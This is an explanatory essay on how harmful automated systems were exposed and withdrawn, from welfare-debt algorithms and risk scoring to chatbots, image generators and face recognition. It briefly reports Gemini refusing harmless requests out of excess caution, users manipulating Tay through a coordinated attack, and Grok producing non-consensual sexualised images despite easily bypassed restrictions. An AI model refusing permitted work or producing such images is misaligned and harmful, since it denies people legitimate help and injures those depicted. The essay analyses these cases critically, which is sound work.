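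In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's chief legal advisers, told the government that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averages alone, and confirmed that this decision followed advice about the legal challenges. According to Victoria Legal Aid, the government conceded Amato's case in a letter to the Federal Court on 25 November. Two days later it agreed to a court declaration that her debt was invalid.

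The prospect of a judge ruling on averaging after a contested hearing was enough to prompt the withdrawal, so no such ruling was needed. The government had kept the scheme going through hundreds of private defeats and a wave of bad publicity, but a public judgment in Amato's favour would have applied to everyone in her position. Journalists and campaigners also contributed a good deal by showing recipients that they were not alone and keeping the scheme in the news, and Victoria Legal Aid used the media in its own advocacy. But the timing suggests that the lawsuit was the immediate cause of the withdrawal.

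It took longer to establish what officials had known. In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and wrote that a blunder is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. A new government then set up the royal commission, which published thousands of documents, including many that the class action's lawyers had never seen. By 2026 Beach described the claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law as strong for the years after 2017. Recipients could use old payslips to show that the arithmetic was wrong, but evidence of what officials knew emerged only because an inquiry had the power to demand it.

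Another error in Australian benefits was revealed with much less conflict. In February 2023, during the royal commission, the two agencies responsible for welfare told the Ombudsman about a problem with "income apportionment", a different way of assigning pay to fortnights that they had used before December 2020. Ombudsman Iain Anderson wrote in *Commonwealth Ombudsman public statement regarding OMI Income Apportionment Lawfulness* that the tribunal had sent some debts back for recalculation, which raised doubts about the method's legality, and that the agencies paused about 13,000 debt reviews. So the tribunal could expose a systematic error when agencies acted on its decisions. It is less certain that the agencies would have reported the problem without a royal commission under way.

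### Michigan: the same arithmetic, with accusations of fraud

Michigan made a similar mistake before Australia did. In October 2013 its unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which compared workers' weekly benefit claims with employers' quarterly wage reports. The software could spread a quarter's pay evenly over all 13 weeks. A worker who earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter and then lost their job would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks of unemployment.

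MiDAS went further than Robodebt by labelling such discrepancies as fraud. It sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped checking after finding work. If they did not reply within ten days, the system could find them guilty, and state law then allowed a penalty of four times the disputed sum. Some people first learned of the accusation when the state took their wages or tax refund.

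The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made without human involvement and found that almost 21,000 of them (93%) were wrong. Counts that include cases with some human involvement put the number of people falsely accused at about 40,000.

Lawyers who handled unemployment appeals, including a clinic at the University of Michigan, noticed that many clients faced the same unexplained charge. Claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings later that year. The state's auditor general published critical audits in 2016, after the practice had ended. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a study of cancelled government systems, dates MiDAS's automated fraud assessments to 2013–2015. The agency withdrew only that feature and kept the software for other work.

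That was about two years from launch to withdrawal, less than half as long as Robodebt took. The severe penalties may partly explain the difference. Someone accused of fraud and billed five times the original sum has more reason to find a lawyer than someone who can pay off a smaller debt in instalments, and lawyers were the people who could see the pattern.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

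A computer model helped choose which Dutch families were harmed, but officials and judges determined how severely. The country's tax administration pays working parents an allowance towards childcare, and the parents must cover part of the cost. For years its staff applied an all-or-nothing rule, under which a parent who had received €10,000 and could not document a contribution of €500 might have to repay the full €10,000. Families with several children could owe tens of thousands of euros over a missing signature or a small unpaid share.

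From 2013 the administration also used a risk-classification model, which scored applications and passed the highest-scoring ones to staff for checking. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the national data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Officials also singled out parents without the model. When they suspected a childminding agency of fraud, they pursued whole groups of parents who used it. Removing the model would have changed who came under scrutiny, but the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined some of the people selected.

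The lawyer Eva González Pérez connected many of the early cases. In 2014 the tax administration stopped the allowances of hundreds of parents who used her husband's childminding agency in Eindhoven, and she found that the administration was treating them all the same way. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the administration's treatment of 232 of those families. Reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws then uncovered internal documents, while members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten pressed ministers for answers.

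A parliamentary committee published its findings, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020. The cabinet resigned the following month, more than six years after the first allowances were stopped in Eindhoven. Early official estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the government later recognised well over 30,000 as victims.

Dutch courts did not help these parents the way the test cases helped Australians. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, setting a precedent that favoured the tax administration until the court changed its position in October 2019. Australian appeals set no precedent, so each victory helped only one person.

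### SyRI was a different system

SyRI (System Risk Indication), a separate Dutch system, is easy to confuse with this case. It belonged to the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment. It combined different public bodies' records on matters such as work, tax, housing and debts, and flagged people as worth investigating for fraud. Authorities used it in particular neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones. It did not calculate childcare allowances or send repayment demands.

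Johnson and colleagues conflate two Dutch cases when they write that a court stopped an algorithm that had falsely predicted benefits fraud by thousands of people. They also describe the €30,000 that the government paid to families as compensation for false accusations by an algorithm. The court ruled on SyRI, but the payments and the thousands of families were part of the childcare scandal.

The difference matters because SyRI ended without a large group of known victims. The government did not tell people when SyRI flagged them, and it refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people could use it to avoid detection. A coalition of civil-rights groups and a large trade union therefore challenged the law that authorised the system. On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague held that this law violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, largely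 because nobody outside the government could check how SyRI worked. The claimants did not have to prove that the model had wrongly flagged anyone. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended about six years after its legal basis took effect in 2014.

### Arkansas and Idaho: the price of finding out

Arkansas used a formula to set how many hours of help disabled people could have at home under Medicaid, the American public health programme for people on low incomes. Until 2016, nurses assessed people and set the hours using their judgment. The state then began feeding the assessments into software that sorted people into groups, each with its own allowance of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

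Clients began calling Legal Aid of Arkansas about sudden cuts to their care, and its lawyer Kevin De Liban recognised that the cuts had the same cause. The people affected noticed the harm at once, because a carer stopped coming, but they could not tell what was behind it. The litigation revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which no patient could have worked out from a letter announcing fewer hours. A state court struck down the formula in 2018, chiefly because the state had adopted it without proper public notice, a procedural ground that would have applied equally to a formula without mistakes.

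In Idaho, adults with developmental disabilities learned that a formula had cut their Medicaid budgets. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho asked how the formula worked, and the state called it a trade secret. The ACLU sued in 2012, obtained the formula through the court and hired experts, who found serious flaws in the data the state had used to build it. A federal judge ruled in 2016 that the state's method violated the claimants' right to due process, meaning fair treatment before the government takes something away.

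The claimants' lawyers spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time before they reached a settlement, according to Johnson and colleagues. Two thousand hours is about a year of full-time work for one lawyer. No single client could have paid for that to recover a few thousand dollars of care, so the case depended on an organisation willing to pay for everyone. Murphy thought the Robodebt class action, similarly, could go ahead only because the law firm agreed to be paid only if it won.

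Johnson and colleagues found that withdrawals through courts or regulators took significantly longer than other withdrawals, often several years. This does not show that lawsuits cause the delay, because campaigners tend to sue owners who have already refused to give in, and people subject to a benefits formula cannot pressure its owner by switching to a competitor.

### Disputed systems elsewhere in Europe

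Robodebt, MiDAS and the care formulas at least produced a letter or a cut that people could take to a lawyer. Most of the European systems now in dispute, like SyRI, select people for investigation. An honest claimant who passes a check may never learn that a risk score prompted it, and one who is investigated repeatedly can't tell whether it's because of bias or bad luck. Outsiders have therefore had to find the pattern in data or source code. The disputes in Sweden, France, Denmark and Britain were all unresolved at the end of 2024, though later decisions may have changed this.

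Sweden's social insurance agency used machine learning to select parents for fraud checks when they claimed benefits for staying home with a sick child. In November 2024 the investigative group Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published an analysis of data they had obtained from an oversight body. They found that the system disproportionately selected women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without a degree. The agency rejected the criticism at the time, and Amnesty International called on it to stop using the system.

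France's family benefits fund, the CNAF, has given millions of households a risk score since about 2010. La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group, obtained the source code of earlier versions and found that having a low income, being unemployed or receiving a disability benefit could raise the score. It published its analysis in 2023, but the fund did not withdraw the system. In October 2024 a coalition of 15 organisations asked the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, to stop the scoring.

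Denmark's benefits authority, Udbetaling Danmark, used dozens of fraud-detection models, some of which looked for unusual living arrangements or ties to other countries. Amnesty International criticised them as mass surveillance in November 2024, and the authority disputed that description. The French and Danish criticism led to far less public anger than the English exam grades did.

Amsterdam is the exception, because the city itself tested its system and gave it up. It spent years developing Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications needed investigation. An early version wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, so the developers adjusted the training data to make it fairer. In a live trial in 2023, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it did no better than the city's caseworkers. A council representing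 welfare recipients had opposed the project from early on, but the city ended it after seeing the results of the trial.

In Britain, several local authorities stopped using automated risk checks on benefit claims between 2013 and 2020, according to Redden and colleagues. The national welfare department kept expanding its use of machine learning. One of its models looks for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. An internal assessment, made public in December 2024 through a freedom-of-information request, found that the model selected people at different rates depending on their age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department kept using the model, arguing that it was still reasonable and proportionate and that a member of staff always made the final decision. Claimants do not receive their scores, so people the model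 had wrongly selected still could not tell that this had happened to them.

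## Chatbots and image generators: a harm that anyone can reproduce and share

People who use a chatbot or an image generator see its output and can publish a copy within a minute, which benefit claimants could not do with a risk score. Companies have also withdrawn these products far sooner than governments withdrew benefit systems, sometimes within a day of launch.

The following table lists six well-known cases. It includes only systems that were withdrawn quickly, so it can't show how often a viral failure leads to a withdrawal.

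| System and owner | Launch | What set off the outcry | Time from launch to removal | What the owner removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tay (Microsoft) | 23 March 2016 | Racist and antisemitic tweets | Within 24 hours | The whole chatbot |
| Lee Luda (ScatterLab) | 23 December 2020 | Hateful replies, and private messages used as training data | About 20 days | The whole chatbot |
| Galactica (Meta) | 15 November 2022 | Convincing but false scientific text | Two days | The public demo; the model stayed available to download |
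| Gemini's images of people (Google) | 1 February 2024 | Historically false pictures, such as Black soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms | Three weeks | Pictures of people, for about six months |
| Instagram feature of Muse Image (Meta) | 7 July 2026 | Use of people's photos without asking them | Three days | The use of public Instagram accounts; the image generator stayed |
| "Create image" in Google Earth (Google) | 30 July 2026 | Realistic fake satellite pictures | One day | The button in Google Earth, until Google has stronger safeguards |

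### From Tay to Google Earth

Microsoft designed Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24 and gave it a Twitter account, where anyone could read its tweets. The company already ran a similar chatbot in China, XiaoIce, which had about 40 million users, and it had built filters and run user studies before launching Tay. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, wrote in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) that a group of users had exploited a vulnerability in a "coordinated attack". Some of them told Tay to repeat what they typed. Microsoft took Tay offline within 24 hours, IBTimes UK reported in *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016). Lee promised to bring it back only when Microsoft could better anticipate such attacks. A week later, Microsoft accidentally reactivated Tay during testing and switched it off again.

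Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, attracted about 750,000 users in its first weeks. Johnson and colleagues list it among the chatbots that became prominent because users' exchanges with them went viral. Some of its replies contained hateful remarks about lesbians and disabled people. Around the same time, users of another app from Luda's developer, the start-up ScatterLab, learned that the company had trained Luda on private messages they had uploaded for relationship advice. ScatterLab had collected the messages long before, and those users might never have learned about the training if Luda had stayed obscure. The company suspended Luda in January 2021 and launched a retrained version in October 2022.

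Meta trained Galactica on scientific papers and textbooks and offered it as a tool for summarising research and writing reference articles. Scientists tried it on subjects they knew and posted the results, which included invented papers credited to real researchers and an article on the history of bears in space. Meta closed the demo after two days.

Image generators often draw some kinds of people far more than others, for example by making nearly every doctor a white man. Google tried to correct this in its chatbot, Gemini, by tuning it to show a range of people. The tuning also applied to requests where a range made no sense, such as German soldiers in 1943, so Gemini produced false pictures. Google said the model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. After the pictures spread in February 2024, Google paused all images of people, but Gemini could still answer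 questions and draw other things.

Muse Image, which Meta launched in July 2026, let people name a public Instagram account and use its photos as material for a new picture. The setting was on by default for public accounts, and Meta did not alert people when somebody used their photos, according to Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown*. The actor Hannah Einbinder urged Instagram users to turn the setting off. On 9 July SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, did the same, and called anything short of a "clear and conspicuous opt-in" unacceptable, as The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026) reported. Meta could have met that demand by changing the default. Instead it removed the feature the next day and kept the rest of Muse Image. (An overview by Stan (2026), in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*,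 put the feature's life at a week. The times given in Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) put it at three days and under five hours.)

Three weeks later, Google added a button to Google Earth that generated pictures from its satellite, aerial and 3D data. Google suggested using it to visualise history or plan property developments. But journalists and researchers use Google Earth to check whether pictures of wars and disasters are real, and many of them objected at once. Henk van Ess, an online investigator, used the button to add a nuclear reactor that does not exist, as Combs reported in *Google 'rolls back' controversial Google Earth AI feature* (2026). Google first answered that the pictures carried an invisible watermark and that its policies banned misleading uses. Such a watermark helps only people who think to check for it and have a tool that can read it. On 31 July Google rolled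 the feature back "while we work on implementing stronger guardrails", according to The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026).

Only Tay and Lee Luda disappeared completely, and Luda later returned. In the other four cases, the company removed a demo or a single feature and kept the model behind it. Google's statement about Google Earth, for example, did not cover Nano Banana 2, the image model the button used. Anyone could still alter a screenshot of a satellite picture with another image generator. The critics did get rid of the easiest version to use, which was built into a product people trusted.

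### Why a screenshot was enough

A screenshot alone is weak evidence because it can be forged or lack context. It becomes strong evidence when strangers can type the same request and get a similar result, as a psychologist did with Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot. Outsiders could rarely check a benefits formula so easily.

Large numbers of users also find failures that a small team of testers would miss. Suppose a chatbot gives a shocking reply once in every 100 attempts. A tester who tries five times has about a 5% chance of seeing it. If 1,000 users try once each, the chance that at least one of them sees it is above 99.99%, and that person can make it public by posting it.

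For the same reason, a viral screenshot reveals little about how often a system fails. In September 2020, Twitter users posted test pictures in which the site's automatic cropping tool seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. Twitter promised at once to work on the problem. Its researchers later measured a 4% difference from equal treatment in favour of white people, a real bias but much smaller than the most striking posts suggested. Twitter then stopped using the tool for most pictures. I suspect few people would have noticed a 4% difference without the extreme examples.

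One picture of a Black soldier in a Nazi-era uniform was enough to prove that Gemini's correction for racial and gender bias had gone wrong. The original bias was harder to prove because it appears only in a count across many pictures, not in any single picture of a white male doctor. The backlash therefore stopped the overcorrection within days, while the original bias had never caused an outcry large enough to make Google withdraw anything.

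In all these cases, people could also easily tell whose system had caused the harm. Tay tweeted from its own account, and the Google Earth pictures came from a Google product. The companies could not blame a contractor or an official who had made the final decision, as owners of benefit systems often did. Microsoft did blame malicious users, but it also took full responsibility for failing to foresee the attack.

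Finally, the owners could switch these systems off without replacing them. Johnson and colleagues found that stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than systems that other work depended on. When courts struck down formulas for allocating home care, officials had to rush to find another way to assess people. By contrast, Google Earth had worked for two decades without an image button. Most of the six products were also too new for many people to depend on them, unlike GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model whose removal in 2025 upset devoted users.

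### Objecting before much harm had happened

Tay's critics reacted to tweets it had already sent, while most of the criticism of Meta and Google in July 2026 was about what people would probably do with the new features.

Most of the evidence against the Google Earth button came from demonstrations. Reporters at the news agency AFP used it to fabricate an explosion in Paris, a bomb crater in Russia and a nuclear site in Iran. GeoConfirmed, a volunteer group that verifies pictures from conflicts, also reported some early misuse, saying it had seen people add military positions and relabel buildings as schools. Google acknowledged that users were sharing pictures that appeared to break its rules. But the coverage did not identify anyone the tool's pictures had deceived or injured.

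Critics could act this early because they had seen similar fakes do damage. An AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon briefly unsettled financial markets in 2023. Early in the American war with Iran, millions of people saw an AI-altered satellite picture of a destroyed US base. In the Meta case, Donald Campbell of the British campaign group Foxglove pointed to the harm that non-consensual AI images had caused over the previous year (Vallentin, *Efter bred kritik*, 2026).

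The critics may have overestimated the danger, but this is impossible to check because the systems were withdrawn. GeoConfirmed thought that spreading false information was perhaps the only practical use of Google's tool. That is probably too strong, since Google said it had seen professionals use the tool for a range of useful purposes. Still, pausing a harmless tool would have done little damage, because planners could have waited for it or used other software, whereas nobody could easily have recalled a convincing fake after millions of people had seen it.

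To object early, critics also have to know that a feature exists. Both companies announced theirs in enough detail for critics to see the risk. Meta's feature would have become harder to challenge once people were using it, because it did not alert the people in the photos. The Identity Theft Resource Center described a woman who learned that a picture used her face only when a colleague told her. Without an announcement, Meta's critics would have had to find such people one at a time.

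### Viral failures that did not lead to withdrawal

OpenAI released ChatGPT 13 days after Meta closed the Galactica demo. ChatGPT also invented references and stated falsehoods confidently, and users posted plenty of examples, but OpenAI kept it online. People expected different things from the two products. Meta had offered Galactica as a scientific tool, for which invented references are close to disqualifying, while many ChatGPT users wanted help with drafting, programming or entertainment.

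Google reacted differently to two embarrassments in 2024. In May, three months after pausing Gemini's pictures of people, it began showing AI-written summaries above search results to all users in the United States. Screenshots soon spread in which the summaries recommended putting glue in pizza sauce and eating a small rock every day. Google pointed out that some other screenshots were fake, but these two were real. It kept the feature, restricting it for certain kinds of search and making other technical changes. The failures were as easy to share as Gemini's historical pictures, and the advice was arguably more dangerous. But Google saw AI summaries as central to the future of its search engine, and Gemini could operate without pictures of people for a few months.

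So a reproducible failure makes it easy to establish what went wrong and who is responsible, but the owner can still repair the system instead of withdrawing it. The owners lost little by making the six withdrawals in the table. A better test is a case in which the harm was obvious and the owner wanted to keep the feature.

### Grok's sexualised images

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, runs inside his social network, X. Users could reply to a photo of someone with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would publicly post the altered picture. Such edits began to attract attention in May 2025. By late December they had become a craze, aimed mostly at women and girls. Reuters counted 102 attempts to put women in bikinis during ten minutes on 2 January 2026. A separate analysis of 24 hours on 5 and 6 January estimated that Grok was producing 6,700 sexually suggestive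 or "nudified" images an hour. In a sample of 20,000 Grok images from the week around New Year, about 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.

The evidence was at least as good as in any of the six quick withdrawals. Grok published the pictures under its own name, anyone could repeat the request, and the people in the photos were already being harmed. Yet xAI took about two weeks to impose a serious restriction after the press coverage began:

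- **2 January 2026.** French ministers report the images to prosecutors. Musk responds with laughing emojis to a Grok picture of a toaster in a bikini.
- **5 January.** Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacts X.
- **9 January.** The Grok account on X stops making images for people who don't pay. They can still use X's "Edit image" button and Grok's separate app and website. The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, says a ban on X is among the options.
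- **10 and 11 January.** Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok.
- **12 January.** Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X.
- **14 January.** California's attorney general announces an investigation. Starmer tells Parliament that X is acting to comply with British law. X then announces that the Grok account will no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

Critics called the first restriction "monetizing abuse" because it made creating the pictures a subscriber benefit, according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*. The second restriction applied to subscribers too, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

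Accounts of the second restriction differ because X announced two measures at once. The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation ‘remains ongoing’ as X claims to have restricted Grok use* reports them separately. The Grok account would stop editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing, and this applied to all users worldwide. X would also stop users from generating new pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in countries where such pictures are illegal. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, described the whole ban as limited to those countries, which seems to merge the two measures.

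Neither measure worked completely. Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, noted that the changes reportedly did not cover the Grok Assistant, another way to use the chatbot on X. People in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate pictures of real people in swimwear on the morning of 15 January. TechSpot (2026) reported that the block was said to be easy to bypass. Grok's separate app and website continued to produce such images, and xAI had limited image generation there to subscribers by 19 March. In June people were still making sexual deepfakes with Grok. By the definitions used here, xAI made a partial repair and never withdrew the system.

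### Did users or regulators force the change?

The pressure came mainly from people other than Grok's users, many of whom were making the pictures. The people harmed were those pictured, whose photos a stranger could alter without asking. Some of them complained publicly, and journalists and researchers measured the scale of the problem, which made it hard for governments to ignore. But xAI answered reporters' questions with an automatic message reading "Legacy Media Lies", so there is little sign that press criticism alone would have changed the company's behavior.

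The timing suggests that governments were the immediate cause. X announced its main restriction nine days after Ofcom first contacted it and two days after the investigation began, when two countries had already blocked Grok. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue. The wording of the announcement is stronger evidence, because it made one restriction depend on whether the pictures were illegal in each country. A company worried only about its reputation would have had little reason to do that. The worldwide limit on editing is harder to explain by law alone, and was probably due in part to the general outrage or to the difficulty of running different rules in different places.

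Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, credited the country's Online Safety Act with giving the government the tools to hold X to account, as City AM reported in *Liz Kendall welcomes X’s Grok changes as Ofcom probe continues*. Kendall had an obvious interest in praising the law, but the law does help explain which parts of Grok changed. It covers content that users share with one another, so it applied to pictures on X. It generally does not cover pictures that a chatbot creates for one person without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic. Ofcom (2026) therefore said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service, which also had the weakest restrictions in January. Publicity could also explain this pattern, because only the pictures on X were public.

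The threat of enforcement worked much faster than enforcement itself. Ofcom warned in February that such investigations typically take months, and it was still issuing updates on the Grok case in October (Ofcom, 2026). The national blocks were brief. The Philippines imposed one on 16 January, after X's announcement, and lifted it five days later when xAI promised to remove certain tools. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February. By then, all three governments had given up their strongest means of pressure, although Grok could still produce the images.

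### Removal by app stores and retailers

In two cases from late 2026, the distributor withdrew the chatbot. In November, Apple removed Talkie, a companion chatbot with 11 million monthly users, from its App Store worldwide after reports that its characters had sent sexually inappropriate messages to children (Sorace, *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*, 2026). Amazon removed AI chatbot toys for children from sale after tests found that they produced disturbing content and dangerous advice, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers* (4 December 2026).

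A shop can stop offering a product even when its maker would rather keep selling it, and the shop loses only a small part of its business. But the maker still controls the software. Removing an app from a store normally stops new downloads but does not disable copies already on people's phones, and taking a toy off sale does not disable the ones children already own.

Talkie had been available since 2023, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Apple Pulls MiniMax AI Chatbot From App Store Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026), and many of its characters had romantic undertones. Its messages were as easy to copy as Tay's tweets, but they appeared in private conversations. An adult had to look for the harm, because a child who receives a sexual message from a chatbot may be embarrassed, may not recognise it as a failure, or may want the conversation to continue. An adult also had to look for the harm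 from the toys, because they may not display any text to photograph and a three-year-old can't be expected to report bad advice.

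## Recognition tools: a harm to people who do not know they were scanned

In 2012 Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, began using face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and it did so in hundreds of its shops. When the software reported a match, staff might follow the customer, search them or order them out. Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and discouraged staff from mentioning it, so customers could know that a guard suspected them without knowing that face recognition was the reason. A parent may find a chatbot's disturbing message on a child's screen, but these customers had no such evidence. The system ran for eight years before journalists exposed it.

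### Why accurate software can give mostly false alerts

Face unlock on a phone compares one face with one stored face. Police and shops usually need one-to-many matching, which compares a face with every face on a list. The software turns each picture into a string of numbers, calculates how similar two strings are, and reports a match if the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold gives fewer false matches but misses more people on the list.

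Suppose police scan 10,000 passers-by, two of whom are wanted, and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in 1,000. It will give about ten false alerts and, if it misses nobody, two true ones. The software correctly clears 99.9% of the innocent people, yet about five out of six alerts are wrong, because there are so many more innocent people than wanted ones.

That error rate is invented, and the rate reported in London is far lower. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned in a year, or about one for every 300,000 faces. At that rate, scanning a crowd of 10,000 would produce a false alert about one time in 30. The same deployments led to 962 arrests, so true alerts must have far outnumbered false ones.

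A low error rate does not make a deployment useful, though. The police force for Britain's railways scanned more than 500,000 faces in a London trial that cost £320,000, according to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026). The trial produced one false match, a rate at least as good as the Metropolitan Police's, but no arrests resulted directly from face recognition.

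Detectives also use one-to-many matching after a crime, to compare a face caught on camera with every picture in a database. If the software wrongly matches one picture in a million, searching a database of ten million will produce about ten wrong candidates, even if the culprit isn't in it. The software chooses candidates who look like the culprit, so a witness who sees one of their photos may well identify that person as the culprit. Police may then treat the identification as independent confirmation of the match.

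### Two audits and what the companies did next

Outsiders could not test Rite Aid's system, but they could test commercial software that anyone could pay to use. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined products that classify faces as male or female. This is a simpler task than matching faces, but it also depends on what the software has learned about faces. Two standard collections of test photos consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6% in one and 86.2% in the other), so a product could score well on them while failing on darker-skinned faces.

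Buolamwini and Gebru built a test from photos of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries, and sorted the faces by gender and skin type. They ran the photos through gender classification products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

A year later, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reported the results of repeating the test on products from the three companies the first audit had named, plus two others, Amazon and Kairos.

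| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, first test | Same, second test | Error for all faces, second test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Amazon and Kairos, which it did not name, had error rates for darker-skinned women about as high as the named companies' had been before the audit. If the whole industry had been improving at the same speed, these two should have improved too. The comparison is unusually good evidence that publicity changes products, because most accounts of a backlash have no comparison group.

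The comparison has limits. It covers five companies, and nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos the first time, so those two may also have improved from a worse start. The named companies knew what kind of test to expect, and they repaired their products without withdrawing any.

### How secret use came out

Reuters found Rite Aid's system partly by visiting the chain's shops in Manhattan and central Los Angeles, where its reporters recognised the cameras. They also interviewed people who had worked with the system. In July 2020 Reuters reported that Rite Aid had installed it mostly in poorer neighbourhoods with few white residents. The company said it had switched the cameras off.

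In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years. The system had stopped more than three years earlier, so the ban did not cause the withdrawal, but the FTC's investigation revealed details that no customer could have collected. The software had produced thousands of false matches. In one five-day period it reported more than 900 sightings of a single person, in about 130 shops across the country. Staff had searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

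Clearview AI, a small New York company, copied about three billion photos from social media and other websites. Its app let police upload a picture of a stranger and find other photos of the same person. Clearview had no cameras for reporters to spot, but public-records requests to police forces turned up some of its sales material, and one of the researchers involved alerted Kashmir Hill, a reporter at *The New York Times*. In January 2020 Hill reported that more than 600 law-enforcement agencies had begun using the app. BuzzFeed News obtained a leaked list of Clearview's customers the next month.

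New York's police department (NYPD) said it had no formal relationship with Clearview. The leaked records showed that people with NYPD accounts had run more than 11,000 searches, and emails later released after a records request showed that the department's contacts with the company went back to 2018. The department's statement could still be true, because Clearview gave free trials to individual officers. BuzzFeed News found other police forces whose leaders learned from reporters that their staff were using the app. Leaders can't respond to a backlash by withdrawing a tool if they don't know their staff are using it.

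Wrongful arrests also exposed the technology. In January 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family and held him for 30 hours over stolen watches. A face search had picked out his old driving-licence photo, and a security contractor who had seen only the shop's video then chose him from a set of photos. Williams learned the cause because a detective compared him with the picture and remarked that the computer must have got it wrong. Without that remark, Williams might have blamed the arrest on a mistaken witness.

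*The Washington Post* had counted at least eight such arrests in the United States by January 2025. The true number is probably higher, since police often leave face recognition out of their reports and a suspect who accepts a plea bargain may never learn it was used. Detroit paid Williams $300,000 in 2024 and agreed not to arrest people based solely on a face match. Its police could still use the software, so this was a repair rather than a withdrawal.

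### Company moratoria and city bans

In June 2020, amid protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large companies announced limits on their face recognition businesses over four days. IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition. Amazon barred police from using its product for a year, and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a national law governed it.

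All three had appeared in the audits, which gave critics well-known figures to quote. But by then the first audit was more than two years old and the second more than one, so the protests better explain the timing. These companies also lost little by leaving the police market. Microsoft said it had not sold face recognition to American police forces. Specialist suppliers such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview carried on, so the moratoria did not stop police from buying the technology.

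City governments could go further because they controlled what their own police used. San Francisco banned its departments from using face recognition in May 2019, and Somerville, a city of about 80,000 people next to Boston, followed a month later. Somerville's councillors voted unanimously, before any local scandal. They did not have to prove that a face search had harmed a particular resident, and no police unit yet relied on the tool. Banning a tool before it is used avoids the hardest problem in this field, finding the victims, although such a ban is not a withdrawal.

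Bans on face recognition are difficult to enforce because people do not know when they have been scanned. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, where city rules barred face recognition, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. In 2025 it reported that police in New Orleans had received live alerts from a private network of face recognition cameras for two years, although a city ordinance allowed only searches for particular suspects in violent crimes. The police chief paused the alerts after the newspaper began asking about them.

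### Twitter's cropping tool and Zoom's backgrounds

Anyone can check how some face-processing tools perform. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a Canadian doctoral student, posted screenshots of a video call in which Zoom's virtual background had erased a Black colleague's head. Twitter's preview then cropped the screenshots to show Madland, who is white, and left the colleague out.

Twitter's software predicted which part of a picture people would look at first and cropped the preview to show that part. Users could test it without seeing the code by making tall images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other, then swapping the positions. The company's own study found a 4% bias towards white people and an 8% bias towards women. Twitter's phone app began showing most pictures whole in May 2021, eight months after users first posted their tests.

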